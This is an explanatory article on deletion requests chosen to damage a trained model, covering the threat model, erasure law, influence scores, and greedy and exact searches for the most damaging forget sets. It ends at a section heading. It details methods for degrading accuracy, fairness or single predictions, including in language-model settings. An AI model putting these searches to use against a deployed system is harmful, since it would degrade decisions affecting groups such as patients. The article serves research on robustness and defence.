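# Deletion requests chosen to damage a machine-learning model

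## What is a harmful deletion request?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Interest in it grew largely out of privacy law. People in the European Union and California can ask an organisation to delete their personal data, and the organisation may then have to change a model it trained on those data. A harmful deletion request uses this process to damage the model. The sender picks real training examples whose removal will make the model less accurate, less fair or easier to fool. This can be called subtractive poisoning because it only removes real examples, whereas in insertion poisoning an attacker adds crafted ones.

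Suppose a hospital trains a model on 50,000 patient records to flag people at risk of a disease, and 1,000 of those records come from a minority in whom the disease looks different. A campaign persuades 900 of these 1,000 patients to make genuine requests to withdraw their records. The hospital deletes the records and retrains the model. Average accuracy barely changes, because the minority makes up only 2% of the patients. But the new model has only 100 examples of the disease's pattern in the minority, so it misses more cases among the minority's future patients.

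Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, use a simplified setting in which such harm can be calculated exactly. The population is divided into subpopulations, groups of examples that share features and have the same correct label. The best possible learning algorithm memorises the label of every subpopulation in the training data and outputs a random label for any other, which is right half the time. If a subpopulation makes up a share p of the population, removing all of its training examples raises the overall error by p/2, while removing all but one has no effect. For a subpopulation of 2%, removing them all raises the overall error by one percentage point and the error within the subpopulation from zero to 50%. Neural networks presumably decline less abruptly, but the example shows why the same number of deletions can do a lot of harm or none.

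### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the training set and A the learning algorithm, so A(D) is the trained model. A deletion request specifies a forget set S, a subset of D. The retained data is D ∖ S. The reference point for all unlearning is plain retraining, which means discarding A(D), running the algorithm from scratch on the retained data and deploying A(D ∖ S).

Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give two different models. Exact unlearning therefore means equality in distribution, meaning that the procedure yields each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the deleted data would. Retraining itself meets this definition but is slow. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) includes a faster exact method in its experiments, SISA (sharded, isolated,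 sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each shard and combines their answers. After a deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held the deleted point. This works only if the original training was sharded.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of the trained model A(D), aiming to approximate the retrained model A(D ∖ S) with much less computation. Influence unlearning, one such method, uses the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate how the weights would differ without the deleted points, then applies that change in one step. A crude step can damage the model in ways unrelated to the missing data, so the cleanest definition of a harmful request assumes retraining.

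### The attacker's problem

Let g be a number that measures how bad a model is, with larger values worse, and let k be the deletion budget, the largest number of points that the attacker can have removed. (Some experiments state the budget as a share of the training set.) The attacker's problem is then:

**choose S ⊆ D, with |S| ≤ k, to maximise g(A(D ∖ S)) − g(A(D)).**

Cianfarani and Cohen call this difference the requester's utility, and they average it over the randomness of training. The second term does not depend on S and only sets the baseline for measuring damage. The difficulty is all in the first term, because there are more than 10^280 ways to choose 100 of 25,000 training points, and checking any one choice properly takes a full training run.

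The choice of g decides what kind of attack it is:

- the error on one chosen input, such as a particular person's scan;
- the error on one class, or on one subpopulation within a class or across classes;
- the error over all inputs;
- a fairness gap, for example the equalised-odds gap, which is the average difference between two groups in true-positive and false-positive rates;
- the error on perturbed inputs, meaning inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to cause a mistake.

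An attacker can also target the confidence that a model attaches to its predictions, as in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025). For language models, *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) considers an attacker who wants to remove a model's information about certain people or things without naming them in a request. The attacker instead requests the removal of other entities whose internal representations overlap with those of the targets.

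### What the attacker knows, and which points they can remove

Solving the problem as written requires knowing D and A, and an outsider may know neither. Jasiorski and colleagues rank attackers by whether they have no access to the system, can see the model's outputs, or can see its weights before and after unlearning. They treat knowledge of the training set separately and call an attacker without it "blind". A survey by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, uses common computer-security labels. A white-box attacker knows the model, the algorithms and the data; a grey-box attacker knows some of these; and a black-box attacker doesn't know the model's internals.

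A black-box attacker can still train a substitute model, find a forget set that damages it, and submit the same deletion requests to the real system. Whether the harm carries over has to be tested. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* uses several substitutes, and *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* uses one from the same model family as the target.

Cianfarani and Cohen use a toy problem to calculate how much an attacker gains from seeing the training data. Two subpopulations each make up half the population, and each has a random number of training examples, N/2 on average. The attacker can delete up to N/2 examples, and deleting all of one subpopulation's examples raises the error from 0 to 1/4. An attacker who can see the data targets the smaller subpopulation and succeeds whenever it has at most N/2 examples, which for large N happens three times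 in four. An attacker who knows only the averages has to guess, and succeeds half the time. The expected harm is 3/16 for the first attacker and 1/8 for the second, a ratio of 1.5. This ratio is a lower bound on how much seeing the data can help an attacker in the best case.

If the developer updates the model after each request, an adaptive attacker can examine every new version before choosing the next point. This can help real attackers because they rank points by rough estimates, which become less accurate as the data shrink. It would not help an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows all of D and faces plain retraining, because only the final forget set counts and they could compute the best one in advance.

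Attackers also differ in whose points they can have deleted. In the narrowest case, a person can withdraw only their own records. A coordinated group can do more. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance novelists that votes on whether all its members should ask for the removal of their books. The objective above gives the attacker the broadest choice, which is any point in D. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* limits requests to a removable set U, so S must lie within U. The best attack within U can do no more damage than the best attack on all of D. Results that allow any point therefore overstate what a handful of real people could do, provided the search for the best set was good.

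Checking that a requested point was in the training data D, for example by comparing hashes, does not stop a harmful request to delete a genuine record. It can stop altered requests, which name changed points or points that were never in D.

### Why random deletion is the baseline

Deleting any data usually makes a model somewhat worse because it has less to train on. A fair measure of an attack therefore compares the drop in accuracy it causes with the drop from deleting a random forget set of the same size. Only the damage beyond that baseline is due to the choice of points.

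Much of the accuracy lost in a deletion attack can come from the number of records deleted rather than the choice of records. Cianfarani and Cohen trained a small image network, ResNet18, on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then removed 9,000 of them with retraining. Random deletion reduced test accuracy to 83.2%, more than four points below the original model. Their attack removed pictures in order of Shapley value, an estimate of how much each one contributes to accuracy on average over many possible training sets, and reduced accuracy to 81.6%, only 1.6 points below the random result. When the attacker recomputed the ranking as the deletions went on, accuracy fell to 62.7%, about 20 points below the random result. A requester who computed the values on a separate sample, without access to the real training set, did less harm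 than random deletion, which Cianfarani and Cohen attribute to a noisy estimate.

The random baseline varies between set-ups. Jasiorski and colleagues removed up to 30% of CIFAR-10 at random, retrained, and lost almost no accuracy. They used a larger starting set and a larger network that had already trained on other images, which probably explains the difference. The unlearning method matters even more. With Fisher unlearning, an approximate method that in their version adds noise to the weights, randomly removing 5% left the same kind of network at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. An attack that reduced accuracy to 10% in that set-up would have done no more damage than random removal. A random baseline is informative only if it uses the same data, model, budget and unlearning method as the attack, and preferably several random draws.

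Researchers also commonly test new unlearning methods on random forget sets. Passing such a test shows that a method can handle average requests, but it is little evidence of how well the method handles requests chosen to damage the model.

### Where the power to delete comes from

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to delete their personal data in certain cases, and the California Consumer Privacy Act provides a similar right. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, said in February 2026 that erasure is one of the GDPR rights individuals exercise most often.

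The right to erasure applies to a stored dataset much as it does to any large database. How far it applies to a trained model was still disputed in late 2026, even in Europe, where regulators have published guidance. The answer depends largely on whether the model counts as anonymous, a question the EDPB (2024) took up in Opinion 28/2024. The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, builds on that opinion in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). Under its guidance, the right covers the model as well as the dataset if someone can extract personal data from the model, but the developer may refuse when the remedy would be disproportionate. For example, the developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be removed from a large language model, because retraining is so expensive. If a person's insurance settlement appears in a model's answers,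 however, the developer must in principle offer a solution.

Not all legal scholars accept the CNIL's view. In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) contrast it with that of Juliussen and colleagues, who hold that Article 17 supports a demand for full retraining because no other method carries a proven guarantee. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues conclude from their own survey that developers cannot yet meet many of the GDPR's requirements by technical means. The EDPB also acknowledges in its draft guidelines on web scraping (2026) that a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a model after training.

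If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts output filters instead. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so the developer never produces A(D ∖ S) and the attack described here does not work. A developer that does retrain may do so periodically and handle requests in batches, normally within one month and at most three. An adaptive attacker would then see one new model per batch instead of one per request. The developer may also ask for proof of ownership if it reasonably doubts whose data they are, which ties the attacker's deletion budget to the number of real people willing to take part. Chosen deletions are therefore probably a nearer-term threat to a modest model that its owner retrains regularly than to a large language model.

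The GDPR also allows an organisation to refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. A request sent to damage a model might qualify, but the organisation would first have to recognise it, and the request would not state the sender's motive.

### Malicious requests and merely skewed ones

The objective does not include motive either. If the same people leave, the resulting model is the same, apart from the randomness of training, whether or not they meant harm. Sincere requests are unlikely to be a random sample because, as Cianfarani and Cohen point out, they depend on people's wishes, characteristics and social circles. In the hospital example, a news story about a data leak at one clinic could prompt the same deletions as a hostile campaign.

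Sincere deletion requests do not always harm the model when they are skewed. Cianfarani and Cohen also simulated two plausible private motives. In one simulation, the people whose pictures the model classified most confidently left first. In the other, people left first if an outsider could most easily detect their presence in the training data. With retraining, both orders gave results close to those of random deletion. However, the simulations used only one dataset and one network, and neither motive was tied to group membership, the kind of skew one would expect to cause harm.

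Data strikes, in which people withhold their data to put pressure on a company, fall in between. Strikers may well want the model to get worse, but they act openly and for reasons that many would call legitimate. To be safe against strikers or saboteurs, a developer has to consider the damage from the worst forget set of a given size. For ordinary requests, what matters is the expected damage under whatever pattern the requests follow, which may be far smaller. A deployed system would receive both kinds of request together. Jasiorski and colleagues suggest that the ordinary requests could worsen an attack by removing even more data, or could weaken it, and they leave the question open.

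## How can an attacker find the points whose removal matters most?

Retraining the model without each possible forget set to find the most damaging one would take too long even for small problems. A dataset of 400 points has about 1.05 billion subsets of size four, and Broderick, Giordano and Meager calculate in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2021) that checking them all at one second each would take 33 years. Faster computers help only with slightly larger sets, because the number of sets grows quickly with their size. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) estimate that testing every set of ten points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per set. Testing every set of eleven would take about four and a half years.

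Statisticians had already studied this search to learn whether a scientific finding depends on a handful of observations. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) defines the most influential set of size k as the k points whose removal changes a chosen quantity most. If the quantity is g, the measure of how bad a model is, finding that set is the attacker's problem. A fast method that always finds the best set probably doesn't exist. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, point out that a close variant of the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time. Attackers have to approximate or exploit the special structure of a simple model.

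### The influence score

The usual approximation gives every training point a weight, 1 if the point is present and 0 if it is absent, and allows fractions in between. Deleting a point then means lowering its weight from 1 to 0. Calculus gives the rate at which the model changes as the weight begins to fall, which can be used to estimate the total change when the weight reaches 0.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and ℓᵢ(θ) for its loss on training point i. Training looks for the θ that minimises the weighted total loss. At the minimum, the gradients of the individual losses cancel out:

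w₁∇ℓ₁(θ) + w₂∇ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ(θ) = 0.

Call the solution with all weights at 1 θ̂. If the weight of point j changes slightly, θ has to move to restore the balance. Differentiating the equation with respect to wⱼ gives

∇ℓⱼ(θ̂) + H · dθ/dwⱼ = 0, and so dθ/dwⱼ = −H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ(θ̂).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves around θ̂. Deleting point j lowers its weight by 1, so the parameters shift by roughly H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ(θ̂). Multiplying this shift by the gradient of g turns it into an estimated change in g:

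**influence score of point j = ∇g(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂).**

From right to left, the terms in the score represent how strongly the point pulls on the parameters, how far the parameters would move without that pull, and how much g changes when they move. Computing the score doesn't require retraining the model.

The derivation requires a smooth loss, an invertible Hessian, and a differentiable g. Accuracy has no useful gradient because it counts correct answers and so changes in jumps. An attacker therefore has to use a smooth substitute, such as the loss on held-out examples. The training loss would not work because, as Hu and colleagues note, its gradient is zero at θ̂, so every point would score zero.

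### Score, sort, remove, retrain

The simplest attack trains the model once, computes a score for every point, and removes the k points with the highest scores. It removes fewer than k if the remaining scores are negative, since removing those points should improve the model. The attacker then retrains on the retained data to measure the actual effect. Broderick and colleagues developed this method for a wide range of statistical models and called its estimate the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. Sorting the scores is enough to choose the set because the method uses a first-order expansion, which predicts the effect of removing a set by adding up the scores of its points. Under that approximation, the best set of size k is the top k points.

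A small example shows how good the estimate is. Suppose the data are eight 0s and two 5s, and the attacker wants to lower their mean, which is 1. The mean counts as a very simple trained model because it is the value of θ that minimises the sum of the losses ½(x − θ)². At θ̂ = 1, the loss on a 5 has gradient 1 − 5 = −4. Each point adds 1 to the curvature, so H = 10. The influence score of a 5 on the mean is therefore −4/10 = −0.40, and the score of a 0 is +0.10.

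Here the attacker correctly removes the 5s first, but the scores underestimate the effect. Deleting one 5 lowers the mean to 5/9, or about 0.56, a change of −0.44, which is slightly larger than the estimate. Deleting both lowers the mean to 0, a change of −1, while the two scores add up to only −0.80. The estimate falls short because it treats the dataset as if it still had ten points. Each deletion leaves fewer points, so the second 5 affects the mean more once the first has gone.

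Retraining at the end corrects the estimated size of the damage and gives a lower bound on the worst case, which is the maximum damage over all forget sets within the budget. The bound holds however crude the scores were, because the attacker's set is one of those sets. If removing the chosen 50 points raises the error by three percentage points, then removing the worst 50 raises it by at least three. When training involves chance, this applies to the average over repeated runs, not to a single run. If retraining reveals little damage, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. Ruling out a worse set requires certified bounds, which use different mathematics.

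### How few points can overturn a finding

Broderick and colleagues tried their method on well-known economics studies. For each, they asked how many observations someone would have to remove to flip the sign of the main estimate or produce a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. They then refitted the model without those observations to check the answer.

| Study and estimated effect | Deletions to flip the sign | Deletions for a significant opposite result |
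|---|---|---|
| Oregon Medicaid, health not poor | 155 people (0.66%) | 219 people (0.94%) |
| Progresa cash transfers, poor households, last period | 697 (6.63%) | 986 (9.37%) |
| Progresa, non-poor neighbours, last period | 30 (0.70%) | 92 (2.16%), not significant on refitting |
| Microcredit in Mexico, business profit | 1 household (0.01%) | 15 households (0.09%) |
| Microcredit in Ethiopia, business profit | 1 household (0.03%) | 66 households (2.12%) |
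| Microcredit in Mongolia, business profit | 16 households (1.66%) | 38 households (3.95%) |

The Oregon study followed a lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Its data on 23,741 survey respondents showed benefits on seven health measures, most with p-values well below 0.01. For most measures, removing around half a percent of the respondents reversed the sign of the estimated effect. For one measure, removing ten people made the result non-significant.

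The Mexican microcredit trial is the most extreme case. It covered 16,561 households and estimated the effect of access to small loans on business profit at −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. One household's score predicted that removing it would raise the estimate by 4.95. Removing it raised the estimate to 0.40, almost exactly as predicted. Removing 15 households raised the estimate to 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55.

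Outliers alone cannot explain why removing a few points overturns some conclusions. The original researchers on Progresa, a Mexican programme of cash gifts to poor families, had already dropped non-poor households with very high consumption, yet the results for the non-poor were still the fragile ones. Broderick and colleagues trace fragility to a ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the size of the change that would overturn the conclusion, and the noise, σ, measures how widely the influence scores spread. The largest shift that the method predicts from removing a share α of the data is σ multiplied by a factor that depends mainly on α and cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)). For α = 1% and normally distributed scores, the factor is 0.0266.

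That product doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96σ/√n, which shrinks as the number of points n grows, while the shift from removing the worst 1% stays at 0.0266σ. In any dataset larger than about 5,400 points, removing the worst 1% therefore moves the estimate further than its margin of error. With 10,000 points, the same approximation puts the typical shift from removing a random 1% at about 0.001σ, so the chosen points move the estimate some 27 times as far. Collecting more data doesn't protect an estimate against losing a fixed share of the data, but it does mean an attacker has to recruit more people, since 1% of a million records is 10,000 requests.

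These percentages do not apply to the accuracy of a classifier. A profit estimate of −4.55 with a standard error of 5.88 is already close to zero, so a small change in the data can flip its sign. Accuracy is an average over many predictions, most of which are not close to changing. The profit estimate is more like a single prediction close to the model's decision boundary.

The approximation also has limits. Broderick and colleagues prove that its error shrinks in proportion to α, while their bound on the true effect shrinks only in proportion to √α, so the error should be small relative to the effect when α is small. But they don't expect the constants in the proof to be useful in practice. In their simulation of a simple regression, the estimate was very good for deletions below 2.5%. It did badly when they tried to reduce a variance, which cannot fall below zero.

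### When points hide or strengthen one another

In the example with the 5s, the scores ranked the points correctly but had the wrong size. The ranking can also be wrong, and in linear regression this can happen even when only one point is removed. Hu and colleagues show that the exact effect of removing one point is its influence score divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is large when the point's inputs are unusual. In the example, all ten numbers had h = 1/10, so dividing by 0.9 changed −0.40 to the true −0.44 and left the order unchanged.

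A line through the origin is fitted to twelve points, with one at x = 1, y = 7, another at x = 3, y = 2, and the other ten at x = 1, y = −1.3. Its slope is exactly 0. The simple attack removes the first point because the influence scores predict that this will lower the slope by 0.35, against 0.30 for the second. But the second point is further from x = 0 and has a leverage of 0.45, against 0.05 for the first. Removing the second point would actually lower the slope by 0.55, while removing the first lowers it by only 0.37.

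*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of influence scores missing the point that matters most. The example has 1,000 points generated along a line with slope −1, plus one point a million units away in both directions, which would be obvious on a scatter plot. That single point changes the fitted slope to nearly +1. Its influence score is tiny because it pulls the line almost exactly through itself, leaving almost no residual (the gap between a point and the fitted line). The simple attack, which removes the point with the highest score, therefore removes an ordinary point and barely changes the fit.

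Correcting for leverage finds the most damaging single point, but it doesn't reliably find the most damaging group. If a dataset contains c identical copies of a point, each with leverage h, removing all of them has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. For the two 5s, this ratio is 2 × 0.9/0.8 = 2.25. Multiplying it by −0.444, the effect of removing one 5, gives the true change of −1. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. Because of it, the most damaging set to remove can be a cluster of similar records, none of which ranks high individually.

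An outlier can also hide another outlier, which statisticians call masking. Huang and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two points that are close to each other and far from the rest. The effect on the slope of removing either point alone shrinks towards zero, because the other still holds the fitted line in place. The effect of removing both stays large, because the remaining data alone then determine the line.

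Interactions can also work against the attacker. Hu and colleagues describe cancellation, in which removing either of two points does damage, but removing both does less damage than removing just one of them. If two such points top the ranking, an attacker who removes both wastes a deletion and undoes part of the harm.

In Cianfarani and Cohen's model of memorised subpopulations, a group's error rises only when its last training example is removed. Masking is therefore complete in any group of two or more examples, and an attacker could not choose among these groups by ranking points by their individual effects.

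Masking occurs in ordinary datasets too. Huang and colleagues looked at the relation between the activity of two genes across 65,539 data points from the visual cortex of mice. Removing 172 points (0.26%) changes the slope from 0.536 to −0.003, but neither the influence scores nor the exact single-point effects found a set of up to 1% of the points whose removal flipped the sign. The same happened with house prices in Ames, Iowa, where removing three houses out of 340 changes the estimated value of a square foot of swimming pool from $208 to −$7. The researchers had thinned the Ames data so that three houses made up roughly 1% of it.

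### Choosing one point at a time

An obvious fix is adaptive greedy selection, which removes only the top-ranked point, refits the model, scores the remaining points again, and repeats until it has used up the budget. In the example, removing a 5 lowers the mean by 0.44. Removing the other 5 from the remaining nine numbers lowers it by a further 0.56, which gives the correct total change of −1.

Rescoring helps against masking because removing one outlier reveals the effect of its neighbour. It also deals with cancellation, since a point drops in the ranking once removing it would no longer do any damage. Hu and colleagues prove this for pairs in their setting, provided the best pair includes the point with the largest individual effect.

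Huang and colleagues compared the methods on three artificial and three real datasets. In all six, removing at most 1% of the points could flip the sign of a regression coefficient. Selecting points in a single pass by influence score failed to find such a set in five of the six cases, and selecting them in a single pass by exact single-point effect failed in four. Greedy selection by exact single-point effect succeeded in all six. This is good evidence for data without an adversary, but only for linear regression with few variables and for flipping a coefficient's sign.

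Greedy selection still never reverses a choice, so it can't find the best set if the point with the largest individual effect isn't in it. Konrad and Kuschnig illustrate this with five points and a budget of three. The greedy search begins with the point that matters most alone, but the best set consists of three other points that matter only together. Researchers have constructed other cases where greedy selection fails. It can also fail on the memorised subpopulations, because the first deletion from a group gains nothing and so doesn't lead the search to the rest of that group.

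For some problems, greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. This guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that each addition to the set contributes less the larger the set already is. Removing similar points often has increasing returns instead. Hu and colleagues show that the diminishing-returns condition generally fails once the approximation includes interactions between pairs of points, and they conclude that even finding a set provably close to the best is likely to be hard.

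Refitting is also slow. On a simulated dataset of 75,000 points with 50 variables, Huang and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds for a single pass of influence scores and 75.54 seconds for greedy selection, about 2,500 times as long. An attacker targeting a linear model can wait that long, but greedy selection can take too long for a neural network, which must be retrained at each step.

An attacker may not need to find the most damaging set, however. Huang and colleagues remark that an analyst would worry about as much if removing three points out of 10,000 could reverse a conclusion as if removing two could. Similarly, a set that does 90% of the possible damage is nearly as useful to an attacker as the worst one, and retraining the model without those points confirms the damage even if the search missed a worse set. A developer can't use such a search to show that the model is safe, because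 it may have missed the worst set.

### An exact search for some linear models

For a narrow class of models, Konrad and Kuschnig remove the need to approximate. Take a regression with a single slope. Let xᵢ be the input of point i and rᵢ its residual. Removing a set S lowers the slope by exactly

**W(S)/G(S), where W(S) is the sum of xᵢrᵢ over the points in S, and G(S) is the sum of xᵢ² over the points that remain.**

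The numerator, W, is the removed points' total pull on the fitted line. The denominator, G, is the sum of xᵢ² over the remaining points. Removing a set can do damage because W is large or because G is small. Plain influence scores don't account for a small G, because they divide by the sum of xᵢ² over all the original points, whichever ones the attacker removes.

The ratio does not split into separate contributions from each point, so sorting doesn't work directly. Konrad and Kuschnig instead use a method for maximising ratios that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967. They start with a guess η for the best achievable ratio and find the set with the largest W(S) − ηG(S). Apart from a constant, this difference is the sum of xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ² over the removed points, so the best set is again the k points with the largest contributions. If the difference for that set is positive, its ratio is above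 η and becomes the next guess. If the difference is zero, no set has a ratio above η and the search ends.

In the twelve-point example, with a budget of one deletion, the search starts at η = 0, where the point at x = 1, y = 7 scores 7 and the point at x = 3, y = 2 scores 6. This first pass is the ordinary influence ranking, and it wrongly picks the point at x = 1, whose ratio is 7/19, or 0.37. With η = 0.37, the scores become 7.37 and 9.32, because the point at x = 3 gets nine times as much credit for the data it would take away. The search switches to that point, whose ratio is 6/11, or 0.55. Another pass picks the same point, so the search stops at the true optimum.

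Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the search always ends and returns the best set of the given size. In tests on datasets small enough to try every subset, it matched the true optimum in every simulation, with more than 10,000 simulations per design. Choosing 100,000 points out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds, and across the main benchmarks the search took a median of three passes and never more than six.

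The proof covers a slope from least squares with one input and any prediction that is a fixed multiple of that slope. When the model adjusts for other variables, the method makes the adjustment once, on the full data, and keeps it fixed while it removes points. A developer who retrains from scratch would redo the adjustment, so the best set to remove under the fixed adjustment may not be the best set under real retraining. With flexible adjustments, the proof guarantees only that the result approaches the right one as the data grow, under conditions on how stable the adjustment is. The exact result does not cover models with several outputs or non-linear models such as logistic regression.

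Konrad and Kuschnig used exact answers to check how much the approximations had missed in the seven microcredit trials. Fifteen deletions were enough to flip the sign of the estimated effect in each trial. Broderick and colleagues had needed 16 in Mongolia, so their approximation had come very close. Greedy selection also usually came close to the maximum damage, though often with different points. Mongolia was again the exception. When the aim was to lower the estimated effect there, the best set of points to delete changed abruptly at one set size. Greedy selection could not undo its earlier choices, so it fell further behind from that size on.

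The paper acknowledges the risk of adversarial use, since someone could look for records whose removal would steer a model. It argues that this sensitivity exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that it is better to make it visible.

### What carries over to deep networks

The derivation of the influence score assumes that training has reached a minimum, that there is only one, and that the Hessian can be inverted there. These assumptions fit deep networks poorly. Many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, and two training runs end at different ones. The Hessian is also enormous. The small image network in Hu and colleagues' experiments has about 100,000 parameters, so its full Hessian would have about ten billion entries. Earlier research they cite found that influence estimates for neural networks are fragile even for single points.

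Hu and colleagues nevertheless got the method to work on that network, trained on 5,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. They used a compact approximation of the Hessian and averaged the scores over five networks trained with different random seeds. For each of 50 test images, they looked for up to 50 training images whose removal would most raise the odds the network gave the correct digit. An attacker would reverse the sign to lower those odds instead. Adaptive selection beat the single pass at every set size, and the result held when they repeated the experiment with other seeds.

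The evaluation took about 28 hours on a large graphics card, even though it saved time by removing five images per step and continuing from the previous networks rather than starting afresh. It also compared the two selection methods with each other, but that comparison does not measure how much either method gains over random deletion.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for the reverse task, using influence scores to choose which images to keep. Its experiments selected between 500 and 5,000 images from pools of 5,000, either handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, and trained a new small network on only those images. These networks did worse on held-out images than networks trained on a random selection. Adding a term for interactions between points helped, but the result still trailed random selection at most sizes.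 Keeping 500 of 5,000 images means deleting 90% of the data, far beyond the small changes for which a first-order expansion is meant. The result therefore casts more doubt on using the scores for large deletion budgets than for small ones.

The linear methods apply more directly when a developer leaves a large network fixed and trains only a simple model on its outputs. Konrad and Kuschnig tested such a case. They used a pretrained language model to convert 5,749 pairs of English sentences into numerical representations, then fitted a regression with a single slope to predict how similar people had judged each pair to be. For one very similar pair, the prediction was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact search found that pushing it above 1 required removing at least 2,545 training pairs, or 44% of the data. For a moderately similar pair, the minimum was 73%. This model was therefore much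 harder to change by deleting data than the microcredit estimates were. But the search covered only the data used to fit the regression, not the data used to train the language model.

The exact algorithm has no counterpart for a network that is retrained in full, and a ranking by influence is only an estimate. Two other methods avoid relying on a single expansion around the trained model. Cianfarani and Cohen ranked points by Shapley value, while gradient search adjusts the deletion weights step by step. These methods are also approximations, so with any of the three, the attacker still has to retrain without the chosen points to learn how much damage their removal does.

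## Can deletions make a model misclassify a chosen input, class or group?

An attacker may care about a single prediction, such as the mark that a grading program gives one student's essay. The attack succeeds if the predicted label changes, so the attacker can look for the smallest forget set that changes it, rather than setting a limit on deletions and looking for the most damage.

### Flipping one prediction in a text classifier

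Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for such sets in logistic regression models that sort texts into two classes. They score and rank the training points much as Broderick and colleagues do, using each point's estimated effect on the predicted probability for one test input. They then add up the scores from the top until the estimated probability crosses the decision threshold, usually 0.5. If it never does, the search fails.

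Suppose the probability is 0.62 and the three strongest scores are −0.05, −0.04 and −0.04. Removing the first two points lowers the estimate to 0.53 and removing the third lowers it to 0.49, so the forget set has three points. A refined version of the search then updates the model's parameters as if those points had been removed, recalculates their scores and checks whether fewer of them would be enough. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average. The refined search never adds points from outside the first set, so it can still miss a cluster of records that affect the prediction only when removed together.

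Yang and colleagues then retrained the model without each set to check whether the prediction flipped. They represented the texts as either word counts or the numerical output of BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Task (training texts) | Features | Test inputs with a set found | Flipped on retraining: single pass | Flipped on retraining: refined | Average set: single pass | Average set: refined |
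|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (6,920) | Words | 78% | 78% | 78% | 247 | 151 |
| | BERT | 79% | 76% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
| Essay grades (11,678) | Words | 12% | 12% | 11% | 352 | 134 |
| | BERT | 9% | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
| Joy or sadness (9,025) | Words | 91% | 91% | 91% | 500 | 345 |
| | BERT | 83% | 78% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech (9,632) | Words | 67% | 65% | 60% | 808 | 415 |
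| | BERT | 53% | 49% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweet sentiment (18,000) | Words | 99% | 98% | 91% | 345 | 177 |
| | BERT | 90% | 73% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

Except on the essays, the search found a set for more than half of the test inputs, and retraining without that set usually flipped the prediction. The refined sets averaged between 1% and 4.4% of the training texts. They were much smaller than the single-pass sets but failed more often. On the tweets with BERT features, retraining flipped only about three in four of the predictions for which the refined search had found a set. An attacker who gets only one attempt would do better to delete some extra points beyond those in the refined set.

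The averages cover only the inputs for which the search found a set, and the set sizes vary widely. A few dozen deletions were enough for many inputs, and a single deletion was enough for some. In one case, the model had wrongly labelled a favourable film review as negative, and removing one hostile review with similar vocabulary corrected the label. In another, removing one essay raised a different student's essay to the top grade, the grade human markers had given it.

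Both of these flips improved the model. Yang and colleagues wanted to help people contest automated decisions, so they counted every flip, whether it created an error or removed one. The word-count model got 30% of the test tweets wrong before any deletion, and an attacker gains nothing from correcting those. Correct predictions also tend to be further from the threshold than wrong ones, so the success rate for causing errors was probably lower than the rates in the table.

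The low rate on the essays may be due more to the estimate than to the model. In logistic regression, the gradient of a predicted probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the threshold but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Influence scores for a very confident prediction are therefore tiny, and even the sum of all the helpful ones may never reach 0.5. Yet a set of deletions that flips the prediction almost certainly exists. Removing every essay below the top grade would leave the model with only top-grade essays to learn from, and it would give nearly everyone the top grade. That set would contain 90% of the data, so a useful attack would need a much smaller set, which the search may have missed.

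Changing a confident prediction generally took more deletions than changing a doubtful one. However, Yang and colleagues found many inputs on which the model was confident and a small set of deletions was still enough to change its prediction. A developer who checks only the uncertain cases would miss these. For such simple models, even the refined search took at most about two seconds per test input on an ordinary processor.

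A real attacker would struggle most with getting the records deleted, since they usually belong to other people. Getting 151 particular reviewers to withdraw their reviews is harder than getting any 151 to do so. Yang and colleagues point out that deleting any one of several different sets of records may flip the same prediction. They see this as a complication for contesting decisions, but it would also give an attacker some choice over whom to recruit.

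### How many images support one prediction?

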